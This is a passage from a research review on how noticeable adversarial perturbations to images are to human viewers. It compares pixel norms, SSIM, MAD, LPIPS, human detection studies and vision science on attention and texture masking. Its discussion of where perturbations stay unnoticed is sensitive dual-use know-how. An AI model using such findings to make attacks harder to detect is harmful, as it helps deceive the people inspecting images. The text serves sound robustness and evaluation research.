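By this calculation, l-infinity is far better than l2 and beats even the 3-norm on the panda. The l2 ratios are large mainly because they include the patterns that change a single red value, which have tiny l2 norms. They also leave out everyone who gave up, which makes single-value changes look easier to notice than they were. Sen and colleagues repeated the calculation counting those people, and again the 3-norm did best on the macaw and the cat, and l-infinity did best on the panda. The 3-norm's overall lead is therefore modest, and is based on three photographs and ten patterns.

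### A limit of 8 levels

Sen and colleagues found that the median threshold for noticing the fast gradient sign attack on the panda photograph was 4 levels, half the usual allowance of 8.

The same limit of 8 levels was too strict for the central rectangle on the cat photograph. The median participant noticed that change only at an amplitude of 35, but Inception v3 began to classify the cat as a lynx at 20. A defender who prepares only for changes within that limit would not consider attacks between those two amplitudes.

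The rectangle is a small, localised change that fooled a network while staying below the visibility threshold, even though nobody had optimised its pattern to do so. However, this is only one photograph, and mistaking a cat for a lynx is a mild error. Sen and colleagues don't report the amplitudes at which changes around the eyes or at scattered pixels would fool the network, so their data can't be used to compare those two placements at equal success.

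### Changes around the eyes

The most important comparison for placement also comes from the cat photograph, where the median threshold was 62 for scattered red values and 37 for red values around the eyes. Multiplying these thresholds by √288 gives l2 norms of about 1,052 and 628.

Sen and colleagues checked the difference with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. At every amplitude, this test compares the share of people who have noticed one change with the share who have noticed the other, then takes the largest gap. It is useful here because it can include people who gave up. The p-value was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, which with 42 participants implies a largest gap of about 52 percentage points.

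Even if the researchers chose the most striking pair of patterns, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Four of the hand-made patterns change 288 values, so there are six possible pairs on each photograph and 18 in total. Multiplying the p-value by 18 to correct for that choice still leaves it below 0.001. The test also treats the two sets of thresholds as coming from different people, though the same 42 participants produced both. People who notice one pattern easily probably notice the other easily too, so this most likely made the test too conservative.

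The change around the eyes may have been easier to see because people attend to the eyes, but the two patterns also differ in at least two other ways, so the cause is unclear.

One is the clustering mentioned earlier. The scattered pattern changes about one pixel in 310, so the changed pixels are roughly 18 pixels apart and each is a separate, faintly tinted dot. Neighbouring pixels, like those around the eyes, usually have similar values, and the experiment's rule moves all values below 128 in the same direction, so a dark area would take on an even tint. People may notice a tinted patch sooner than separate dots, wherever the patch is.

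The experiment didn't include a proper control, which would be a patch of 288 red values somewhere other than the eyes. The closest pattern is the central rectangle, which is also clustered but changes all three colours of 96 pixels. People noticed it on the cat at an amplitude of 35, almost the same as for the eyes. Clustering could explain both thresholds, but changing all three colours also makes a perturbation easier to see. For scattered pixels on the panda, the threshold was 1.85 times as high when only red changed. If the same ratio held for a patch on the cat, people would notice a red-only rectangle at about 65, no lower than the threshold for scattered red pixels. Clustering would then be a poor explanation, and the remaining one would be something about the eyes themselves. This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio measured for scattered pixels on one photograph to a patch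 on another.

The random pixels also fall across the whole photograph, including fur and background, and some of those areas may hide a change better than the area around the eyes does. Without a patch on another, similarly smooth area, the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of the texture under the pattern.

Sen and colleagues reported this comparison in numbers only for the cat. They also made the eye pattern for the panda and the macaw, but they show those thresholds only in box plots, without reporting the medians or a test of the difference. The cat was enough for their purpose, because they were testing whether some norm works for every image, and one counterexample disproves that. But one photograph gives little support for a general claim that changes around the eyes are easier to see, which needs results from many images.

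### What these thresholds can show

Researchers call this procedure the method of adjustment. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) cites a description of it as the simplest and quickest way to find a threshold, and outlines a version in which the researcher records where each observer stops and averages the settings. Sen and colleagues instead used medians, which are less affected by people who gave up.

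The method is better for comparing patterns than for deciding whether a given attack is invisible. Cautious participants will set high thresholds for every pattern and hasty ones low thresholds, but much of this variation cancels out when the same people judge both patterns in a comparison. It still affects absolute figures such as the 4 levels for the panda. Besides the advantages over a casual viewer described earlier, participants had a reason to look hard, because their pay would depend on their performance. Each key press also replaced the picture with a slightly stronger version, so a flicker may have revealed changes that nobody would notice in a still image.

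The order of the trials could affect even the comparisons. Sen and colleagues shuffled the 34 trials once and used the same order for everyone. Each photograph came up ten times. A participant who had already seen one animal's eyes change colour might check the eyes first on the next photograph. With a fixed order, averaging across participants can't remove this effect.

For a viewer who sees only the altered picture, the difference in visibility between changes around the eyes and scattered changes could shift in either direction. Someone who glances only at the cat's face would miss more of the scattered dots than a participant with unlimited time to search. But without the original for comparison, a reddish tint around the eyes might pass as the cat's colouring, while isolated red dots might look like damage. The adjustment experiment can't settle this, because its participants always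 knew what the original looked like.

Other procedures measure visibility without asking people to decide when they are sure. In a two-alternative forced-choice task, participants must pick one of two answers even if neither seems right. The researcher then plots how the answers change with the strength of the stimulus. As *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019) explains, a steeper curve means a smaller just noticeable difference.

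*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) used a related design for perturbations meant to disturb the responses of sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area that helps recognise objects. Fifty people saw two images one after the other and had up to ten seconds to say whether they were completely identical. Because some pairs were identical, the researchers could measure false alarms and correct the detection rates for them. But every trial in Sen and colleagues' experiment contained a change, so anyone who stopped at an imagined difference would have recorded a low threshold.

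Later studies have often tested a few fixed sizes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, for example, tested changes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Its participants almost always missed the smallest changes but detected stronger ones with some consistency. This roughly agrees with the 4 levels for the attack on the panda. However, volunteers in the 2025 face-photograph study described earlier were still guessing when the change was 4 levels. The photographs, attacks and tasks all differed, so one threshold in levels is unlikely to apply to all of them.

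Salamati and colleagues asked people to pick the altered images closest to an original. They found that participants made similar choices, and that these choices could differ from a ranking by the l1 norm. The agreement among participants gives some indirect support for using medians from a few dozen people.

Some papers use the term "just noticeable difference" for a threshold measured without human observers. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) applies it to a classifier and defines the threshold as the point at which added noise makes the classifier output a false label. This threshold measures how strong an attack has to be to fool the classifier, not whether people can see it.

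*GreedyFool* (2020) instead estimates human thresholds with a formula. If I is the maximum brightness in a small window around a pixel, the threshold is 3 + 17 × (1 − √(I/127)) levels for I up to 127, and 3 + 3 × (I − 127)/128 levels above that. This gives 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. *GreedyFool* combines this threshold with other factors, including texture, because visibility depends on much more than brightness. On the panda photograph, for example, the formula gives the same thresholds for the fast gradient sign attack as for the smooth change to every value, but people noticed the attack at 4 levels and the smooth change at 9.5. The formula would also give a cat's eye the same threshold as a patch of background of the same brightness.

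## Detection and rating studies: how well norms and perceptual metrics predict what people report

In most visibility studies, researchers show people finished adversarial images instead of searching for a threshold. They ask people to name the object, grade the damage or say whether someone has altered the picture. This method covers more photographs and attacks than the key-press experiment, and it lets researchers compare people's answers directly with a computed distance. But the answers depend heavily on the question and the viewing conditions.

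### Recognising objects at equal norm

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, separate two assumptions behind pixel norms. One is that a small distance from the original is necessary for an image to look like it, and the other is that a small distance is sufficient. Slight rotations and shifts had already disproved necessity. Sharif and colleagues cite tiny photographs that still look like the same dog or horse at an l2 distance of at least 15.83, out of a maximum of 55.43. Their own experiments tested sufficiency.

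The researchers asked 399 people to sort 25 images each into ten categories. Each person saw one of three sets: unaltered images, ordinary adversarial images, or images with perturbations of about the same norm, designed to mislead people as well as the network. Because each person saw only one set, nobody could recognise an altered image from having seen the original.

| Norm and size | Images | Correct on unaltered images | Correct on ordinary attacks | Correct on images designed to mislead people |
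|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, 4 to 5% of pixels | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2 norm of 6 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity norm of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the l0 test, a member of the team edited the digits by hand until the network read a different digit, and nearly everyone else did too. In the l2 test, both sets of altered photographs came from the same kind of attack at exactly the same norm, but one set started from images with a high score on structural similarity (explained below) and the other from images with a low score. That difference alone moved accuracy from 89% to 57%, so the l2 norm can't be sufficient at this size.

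The perturbations were unusually large, though. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 norm of 6 is 12 times the reference limit of 0.5 and typically changes each value by about 28 levels. The l-infinity norm of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, about three times the usual 8. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people at lower limits. Sen and colleagues add that the study covered only three norms, so they designed their own experiment to test the whole lp family.

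The test also measured recognition rather than visibility. Sharif and colleagues call 6 a reasonable bound for l2 attacks because accuracy on the ordinary attacks was not significantly lower than on unaltered images. But people can recognize a dog in a visibly damaged image, so 89% accuracy is weak evidence of whether they noticed the damage.

### Ratings of 360 attacked photographs

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate how noticeable and annoying the changes to attacked images were. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and attacked Inception v3 with six methods at five strengths each, producing 360 images. Eighteen non-specialists viewed them in a laboratory with controlled lighting, from about seven picture heights away. Each altered image appeared to the right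 of its original, and the observers knew which was which. They graded the change from 5 (imperceptible) through 4 (perceptible but not annoying) down to 1 (very annoying).

Fezza and colleagues averaged the grades for each image and tested how well three norms and 15 metrics from image-quality research predicted those averages. Before computing the linear correlation, they fitted a curve to convert each metric's values into grades. The rank correlation compares only the order of the images by metric value with their order by observers' grades. A perfect metric would score 1 on both, or −1 if its values fall as the grades rise. The table gives absolute values.

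| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.28 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.36 |
| Structural similarity | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.42 |
| l2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.53 |
| l0 norm | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.61 |
| Visual saliency-based index | 0.876 | 0.955 | 0.63 |
| l-infinity norm | 0.517 | 0.645 | 1.12 |

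Fezza and colleagues conclude that lp norms are unsuitable for measuring visible perturbations. Their results support this for l-infinity, but hardly for l2. Only the most apparent distortion metric had a higher rank correlation than the l2 norm, and structural similarity had a lower one. The signal-to-noise ratio had the same rank correlation as l2, as it must when all images are the same size, so its higher linear correlation comes from the curve fitting, not from extra information about human vision.

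This is compatible with the threshold experiment, in which the l2 norm at the visibility threshold varied more than ninefold on one photograph, because the two studies varied different things. Fezza and colleagues varied strength, with the strongest setting of the single-step attack 200 times the weakest, and every attack could spread its changes over the whole image. Most measures that grow with an attack's strength will correlate with grades across such a range. Sen and colleagues instead varied the pattern, which revealed differences in visibility that the norm doesn't capture. Comparing regions is closer to their experiment, because it keeps the norm fixed and moves the changes. A high correlation across Fezza's images therefore doesn't show that the l2 norm, or any other measure in the table, could predict the result of comparing regions.

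The same caution applies to the visual saliency-based index. It gives more weight to differences in places that a model predicts will attract attention, yet it ranked the images no better than l2 did. This is weak evidence about whether attention affects visibility, because weighting by location has little effect when an attack covers the whole picture.

### Structural similarity

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images one small window at a time and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Within each window, it multiplies a term that compares average brightness by a term that compares the pattern:

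(2σₓᵧ + C) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C)

Here σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of the pixel values in the two windows, and σₓᵧ is their covariance, which measures how closely they vary together. C is a constant, usually about 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255.

This formula roughly accounts for masking. Suppose an attack adds noise that is unrelated to the picture, with a typical size of 4 levels and so a variance of 16. The pattern term falls to 58.5 / 74.5, or 0.79, in a perfectly flat window, but only to 1,858.5 / 1,874.5, or 0.99, in a textured window with a variance of 900. The l2 norm is the same in both cases. An attack on a furry face can therefore get a better SSIM score than the same attack on clear sky, whether or not people look at the face.

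SSIM can give a low similarity score to images that look alike and a high score to images that look different. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 between a photograph of a horse and a slightly rotated copy that looks much the same. When they replaced one actor's face with another's, the score was 0.95, higher than the 0.87 they got by adding noise to the original photograph.

The averaging helps explain the second failure. If an attack altered 5% of the windows so badly that they scored 0 and left the rest untouched, the image would still score 0.95. A good SSIM score is therefore weak evidence that people won't notice a change confined to a small region.

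People may react more strongly to concentrated damage than the average error suggests. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) collected 39,680 quality ratings from 775 people who compared clean face images with altered ones. Perturbations built for individual images received lower ratings than universal ones, which apply the same pattern to every image. The paper attributes this to local, condensed distortions that the root-mean-square error doesn't capture. This is an interpretation, since the two kinds of perturbation may differ in other ways, but it is a reason to be cautious about concentrating a perturbation in a small area.

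### Most apparent distortion and colour distance

Larson and Chandler introduced the metric most apparent distortion in 2010, assuming that people judge faint damage and obvious damage differently. For faint damage, the metric estimates where the eye can detect a difference between the images, given the local brightness, contrast and texture, and combines the differences in those places into a score D. For obvious damage, it passes both images through filters that respond to edges and textures of various sizes and orientations, and compares the outputs to get a score A. The final value is D^α × A^(1−α), where α is closer to 1 when D is small, so D dominates when the damage is faint.

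Most apparent distortion (MAD) is a sensible choice of metric for adversarial perturbations, and later researchers used it to score attacks confined to salient regions. But its correlation of 0.977 with people's ratings comes from 12 photographs and attacks that could change the whole image, so it doesn't show that MAD would do as well on concentrated changes. Fezza and colleagues warn that engineers designed most such metrics for damage like compression, blur and transmission noise, which may differ from what an attack produces. MAD also accounts for texture but not for where people look.

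Pixel norms also treat red, green and blue values alike, although a step in a pixel's blue value changes its brightness only about a tenth as much as the same step in green. Perceptual colour distance addresses this. The usual formula, CIEDE2000, converts each pixel to lightness, colourfulness and hue, then weights the differences by how well people can tell uniform patches of colour apart. An attacker who minimises the l2 norm of these colour differences can make larger pixel changes where people are less sensitive to colour.

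However, the formula still compares one pixel at a time. On an image of a single uniform colour, rearranging the changes leaves the total the same, as it does for an lp norm. A colour distance of this kind therefore can't account for masking by texture or distinguish a smooth tint from coarse grain.

### Distance between network features

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares how a neural network responds to two images. The network can be an ordinary classifier. Each of its layers produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position that record how strongly various features are present there. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate the distance in four steps:

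1. They run both images through the network and record the lists at several layers.
2. They rescale each list to an l2 norm of 1.
3. At every position, they subtract one image's list from the other's and square the differences.
4. They average the squared differences over the positions in each layer, add up the layers and take the square root.

The original LPIPS also weights the features to fit human judgements of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues omit this step. Their version weights every position in a layer equally, so it has no model of attention either.

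To check the metric against people, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs of images. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other image for a second, and said whether the two images were the same or different. Some pairs were identical, and participants called 4.1% of those different. The table gives the share of altered pairs they called different. The attacks in the last two rows limit the LPIPS distance instead of a pixel norm.

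| Attack and its three limits | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity: 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| l2 norm: 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Perceptual projected gradient descent, LPIPS: 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack, LPIPS: 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, as the network for LPIPS and found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and visibility. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS followed people's answers more closely than the l2 norm did. The correlation was calculated from averages, with one point for each attack at each limit, so it is evidence that LPIPS can rank types of attack but doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a particular change to a particular photograph.

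The attacks in the last two rows had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, but participants noticed 27% of the changes from one and 9% of the changes from the other. The more visible attack may have come closer to the limit. Even so, a limit on LPIPS doesn't by itself determine how visible an attack will be.

The standard ImageNet l2 limit of 3 falls between the small and medium limits in the table, where participants called roughly a tenth of the pairs different, only a little above their rate for identical pairs. Yet Sen and colleagues' results put one attack of about this size at the median threshold. The gap could be due to viewing conditions, since Sen's participants could switch between versions without a blank screen and take as long as they liked. It could also be due to the networks attacked, since Laidlaw and colleagues used networks trained to resist the attack in question, and attacking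 such networks can produce perturbations that look different.

Laidlaw and colleagues also found that, of the five conventional attacks they tested, those limited by l2 fooled the network most often relative to how visible they were. At the medium limits, l2 and l-infinity attacks were about equally visible, at 12% and 11%, but the l2 attacks fooled the network on 59.0% of images and the l-infinity attacks on 44.3%. They tested each attack on a network trained against it, so the result may not hold for ordinary networks.

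### Fooling the metric

A perceptual metric that uses a neural network can itself be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested this on sets of a reference image and two distorted copies. The researchers kept only the sets where people had voted unanimously on which copy looked more like the reference. They then added a small adversarial perturbation to one copy and counted the attack as successful if the metric reversed its ranking.

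In one example, a perturbation that the paper calls "hardly visible", with a root-mean-square size of 3.53, produced such a reversal. The metric was too sensitive to a change that barely matters to people. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier would look for the opposite error, where the metric gives a low score to a change that people can see. The example doesn't demonstrate that error, but any attack that searches for a low score will tend to find images on which the metric underestimates visibility.

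Older metrics also have errors that attacks can exploit. Sen and colleagues compared structural similarity and a distance between network features with their participants' thresholds, and neither metric matched the thresholds or did better than the 3-norm. So when an attack scores better than its rivals on several metrics, it is probably exploiting what those metrics measure. The scores don't establish whether people would see the perturbation, as Shirian and colleagues acknowledge about their own.

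### Detection rates at common limits

Studies that ask people to spot the altered image report widely different detection rates at the same limit on pixel changes. The table lists the share of altered images that people identified when no pixel value could change by more than the stated number of levels.

| Study | Task | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* (2025) | Say whether a single photograph of a bird is altered | Over half | Over 80% | – |
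| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* (2025) | Identify the altered face photograph in a pair | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues (2020) | Say whether two images differ | 11% | 39% | – |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* (2026) | Say whether a single image is altered | – | 27.4% | 42% |

At 8 levels, the rates run from 27.4% to over 80%. The studies used different attacks, which can produce different patterns within the same limit on the largest change. They also gave participants different instructions. The 330 participants in the bird survey first saw a clean image beside one altered by 8 levels, so they knew what to look for. Four out of five images in that survey were altered, compared with half in the 2026 study.

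The paper describes the 35% for faces as chance performance, but someone guessing between two photographs would be right half the time. Without knowing what answers participants could give and how the researchers scored uncertain ones, it is safer to read this result only as a failure to detect the change.

A second test in the 2026 study compared four attacks, all limited to 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, and about 30% of the images from each of two versions of M-Attack. The researchers told participants that half the images were altered, although all of them were. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the four rates must average about 50%, however visible the perturbations were. The rates therefore rank the attacks by visibility,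 but they don't show that 70% of the M-Attack images would go unnoticed.

The ranking is still useful, because the same paper lists the l2 size of each attack. These sizes correspond to a typical change of about 15.3 levels per value for SSA-CWA, 14.5 for AnyAttack, and 11.2 and 9.2 for the two versions of M-Attack. The two largest attacks were also the two most visible, but l2 size did not predict the finer differences. People picked AnyAttack far more often than the slightly larger SSA-CWA, and they picked the two versions of M-Attack about equally often, although one is over a fifth larger.

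People detect perturbations more easily when they can also see the original image. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) reports that, for an ordinary type of perturbation, people were correct 49.8% of the time when they saw single images and 58.8% when they saw image pairs. For a much larger type, designed to change the network's explanation as well as its label, accuracy rose from 85.0% with single images to 95.7% with pairs. Each survey had 25 participants.

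More successful attacks also tend to be easier to see. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), raising one attack's limit from 10 to 25 increased its success rate from 76% to 100%, and increased people's accuracy in telling altered faces from unaltered ones from 47% to 68%. Participants could answer that they couldn't tell, so the 47% isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

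### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate is the share of altered images that people flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images they flag. A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, and overall accuracy can't replace the two rates when a study has unequal numbers of altered and clean images. In the bird survey, for example, someone who called every image altered would be right 80% of the time.

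A low hit rate can also be misleading. In the 2026 study, participants flagged 42% of the altered images at 16 levels, and the study describes the other 58% as having passed the human check. But participants flagged only 2% of clean images. If they couldn't see the perturbations at all, the two rates would be about the same. The difference means that they could see many of the changes and were careful about reporting them.

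Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate what people can see from how willing they are to report it. In the underlying model, each image gives the viewer an impression of having been altered, and the strength of that impression varies randomly from image to image along a bell curve. Altered images give a stronger impression on average than clean ones, and the viewer flags any image whose impression exceeds a personal cut-off. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell the two kinds of image apart.

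| Limit in the 2026 study | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Expected accuracy with a neutral cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 82% |
| 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 67% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The final one estimates how often the same viewers would be right if half the images were altered and they were equally ready to give either answer. By this estimate, people were fairly good at spotting the attack at 16 levels and better than guessing at 8. The numbers are approximate because the calculation combines answers from people who may have used different cut-offs, but the hit rates alone make the attack look much better hidden than it was.

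False alarms also matter in practice. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, an inspector with the rates measured at 16 levels would flag almost 50 clean images for every altered one.

The simplest protection against a shifting cut-off is to include as many unaltered trials as altered ones and report overall accuracy. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* used this design and found 51% accuracy for perturbations of size 1, where guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence of invisibility than a low hit rate, but only for the conditions tested, in which two images each appeared for a tenth of a second, separated by a grey screen for another tenth.

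### Small panels and rating scales

Many papers that introduce an attack include a small human study. For *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), ten volunteers viewed each altered image beside its original for two seconds, then rated its quality from 1 to 5. A study this small can reveal a large difference between two attacks, but it can't establish that people don't see a change. If 30 independent trials produced no detections, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%. Thirty answers from one person, or about one photograph, provide even less evidence.

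Average ratings can also hide how many people noticed a perturbation. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) had 36 people compare 31 pairs of images and score the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The average stayed below 2 for perturbation limits up to 8 and exceeded 2.5 at 16 and 32. But the average could be just below 2 even if nine out of ten people saw the difference. The share of people who answered 1 is more informative about visibility than the average.

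If experts miss a change, other people probably will too, but experts may also detect changes that ordinary viewers would miss. In the study of hidden patches described earlier, the experts' high detection rate for the rival attack may therefore overstate how visible that attack is to the public.

*How Real Is Real?* (2024) says that few papers on unrestricted attacks, which have no limit on a pixel norm, test their claims on people, and that none of those tests produced statistically significant results. It proposes a standard procedure with a ready-made web application, a written study protocol, a public ranking of attacks and a database of the images. *SCOOTER* is the full version, with more than 30,000 ratings.

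*SCOOTER* also sets a margin of ±0.2 for calling an attack imperceptible. The margin matters because a study with few participants will often find no difference between altered and real images even when there is one. With a margin, researchers have to collect enough ratings to show that any difference is too small to matter. The unrestricted attacks in the benchmark failed this standard. People could easily distinguish their images from real ones, although earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible.

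*SCOOTER* suggests using the ratings to build a metric that agrees better with people. Whether such a metric could judge placement would depend on the images people rated. If nearly all the perturbations in those images cover the whole picture, the ratings contain little information about how visible the same change would be on an animal's eyes or in the background.

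## What vision research says about attention, texture and small changes

Vision scientists were measuring how well people see faint patterns and notice changes to photographs long before adversarial perturbations. Their results lead to opposite predictions about placement. People see a faint pattern better where they look and attend, so a perturbation on an animal's face should be easier to notice there than elsewhere. But texture and strong contrast make a faint pattern harder to see, and a furry face has a lot of both, so the perturbation should be harder to notice there.

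### Where the eye points

The usual measure of how well people see faint patterns is contrast sensitivity. A researcher shows an observer a small patch of stripes and reduces their contrast, which is how far the light and dark stripes depart from the average brightness, as a fraction of that average. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast at which the observer can still detect the stripes, so someone who needs a contrast of 2% has a sensitivity of 50. Sensitivity also depends on the width of the stripes, which researchers describe in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that fit into one degree of the visual field.

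At the centre of gaze, people's sensitivity to contrast is highest for stripes of about 2 to 6 cycles per degree and falls quickly for finer and coarser ones, according to earlier work reviewed in *Presaccadic Attention Enhances and Reshapes the Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Kwak, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Sensitivity drops markedly away from the centre, where people also lose the ability to see the finest stripes. At equal distances from the centre, people see better to the left and right than above or below.

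These figures can be converted into pixels for a given viewing distance. A photograph 299 pixels wide that fills 14 degrees, about the width in Elsayed and colleagues' laboratory, has about 21 pixels per degree. Its finest possible grain, which alternates light and dark pixels, has about 10.7 cycles per degree, which is beyond the range people see best. Patterns that repeat every 4 to 11 pixels are within that range, so an attack that produces small blotches should be easier to see than one that produces single-pixel grain of the same contrast. Doubling the viewing distance roughly doubles the cycles per degree of every pattern, which makes the finest grain even harder to see.

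### Attending without looking

People can also attend to a place without moving their eyes to it, which psychologists call covert attention. Carrasco, Penpeci-Talgar and Eckstein (2000) measured its effect in *Spatial covert attention increases contrast sensitivity across the CSF*. Six observers fixed their eyes on the centre of a screen while a striped patch appeared for a tenth of a second at one of eight places 3.2 degrees away, then said whether the stripes were vertical or horizontal. In half of the blocks of trials, a small circle appeared beside the patch's location just before the patch did. In the other half, the circle appeared in the centre and gave no hint of the location. Contrast sensitivity was higher when the circle marked the location, for stripes from 0.5 to 10 cycles per degree.

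A hint about location can help an observer detect a faint patch without improving vision, because the observer can ignore the other seven places, where random variation might look like a patch. Carrasco and colleagues found that a model of this uncertainty could explain the benefit in their first experiment, but not in later experiments that left less doubt about where the patch was. They concluded that attention also strengthens the signal.

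In *Attention enhances contrast sensitivity at cued and impairs it at uncued locations*, Pestilli and Carrasco (2005) flashed a dot at random beside one of two locations, then showed a patch at each, one on each side of the centre. A line then marked the patch to report, which the dot did not predict. Compared with a dot in the centre, a dot beside one location raised contrast sensitivity there and lowered it at the other. Sensitivity at the cued location averaged 1.23 times that at the uncued location at 4 degrees from the centre and 1.21 times at 9 degrees, so a pattern at the uncued location needed a little over a fifth more contrast to be reported equally well. There were only four observers, one of them an author, but each completed 3,750 trials, and all four had higher sensitivity at the cued location at both distances.

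Other experiments have found benefits of broadly similar size:

- Phu, Kalloniatis and Khuu (2016), in *The Effect of Attentional Cueing and Spatial Uncertainty in Visual Field Testing*, told six people where a small spot of light would appear in a clinical eye test. Their sensitivity away from the centre rose by about 2 decibels, which on that test's scale is a factor of about 1.6. Some of this may come from knowing where to look for the spot.
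- Attention helps even within the small area of sharpest vision. In *Frequency-dependent modulation of foveal contrast sensitivity by fine-scale exogenously triggered attention*, average sensitivity was 10.1 with a cue to the place and 9.03 without one. The gain was for stripes of 4 and 8 cycles per degree, the coarser ones tested.
- Kwak and colleagues tested 12 people who were about to move their eyes to a patch 6 degrees away. Peak sensitivity at the patch rose before the eyes moved, by 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations depending on the direction. The range of visible stripes also extended to finer ones.

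These experiments all used brief stimuli, but someone inspecting a photograph sees a still picture for several seconds, and attention may have a larger effect in that case. *Attentional Modulation of Temporal Contrast Sensitivity in Human Vision* (Motoyoshi, 2011) reports an experiment in which observers watched for a grating that faded in gradually at the edge of vision, sometimes while identifying letters in the centre. The letter task reduced sensitivity much more for slowly changing gratings than for flashed ones. A perturbation in a still picture is more like the slowly changing gratings, so the ratio of about 1.2 may be too low for a viewer absorbed in another part of the picture.

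Attention can also change how strong a visible pattern looks. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a 2004 experiment by Carrasco, Ling and Read in which a cue beside a striped patch made the patch's contrast look higher than it was. If the same is true of perturbations, people grading an image will rate damage as worse in the places they attend to.

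### Finding a change

People may fail to find a change even when they are able to see it. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated a photograph with an altered version until the observer spotted the difference. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds. The changes were large, such as an object vanishing, moving, or turning from blue to red. Five other people had described each scene beforehand. Anything that at least three of them mentioned counted as of central interest, and anything that none of them mentioned counted as marginal.

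Observers took an average of 4.7 seconds to find central changes and 10.9 seconds to find marginal ones, although the marginal changes covered more of the picture. When Rensink and colleagues removed the blank screens, people found the changes in 0.9 seconds on average, with no significant difference between central and marginal ones. Naming the changed object in advance also made the search much faster, and when the name was always correct, the difference between central and marginal changes was no longer significant. The marginal changes were therefore visible, but people were slow to find them because they attended to other things first.

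In the tests of adversarial images described earlier, Sen and colleagues' participants could notice a change by its flicker, but Laidlaw and colleagues' blank screen removed that cue. Attention should therefore matter more in Laidlaw's test than in Sen's.

Contrast, as well as importance, affects how easily people find a change. In *Change Blindness Is Influenced by Both Contrast Energy and Subjective Importance*, Zuiderbaan, van Leeuwen and Dumoulin (2017) made 108 edits to greyscale photographs and timed 60 people as they looked for the changes. They measured importance by how much of the changed area overlapped with lines that five people had drawn over the parts of the scene they considered important. They also calculated how much each edit altered the local contrast. The table gives median search times.

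| Importance of the changed area | Smaller change in contrast | Larger change in contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 7.1 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Higher | 5.3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

People found large changes to important areas fastest, by more than the two separate advantages would predict. The edits in the four groups did not differ significantly in size, distance from the centre or average contrast. But the evidence for an effect of importance alone is weaker than the table suggests, because the effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058) when Zuiderbaan and colleagues used rankings instead of splitting the edits into high and low. People marked important parts by drawing lines, so the measure of importance may partly reflect where the outlines are.

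*Picture Changes During Blinks* (O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues, 2000) recorded where people were looking, which none of the experiments above did. It used the same kind of central and marginal changes with ten observers, but switched the picture whenever the observer blinked. People detected somewhat less than 60% of changes when the eye was within 1 degree of them, and only about 10% when it was between 2 and 10 degrees away. At most of these distances, people detected central changes slightly more often than marginal ones, so interest may have a small effect beyond attracting the gaze.

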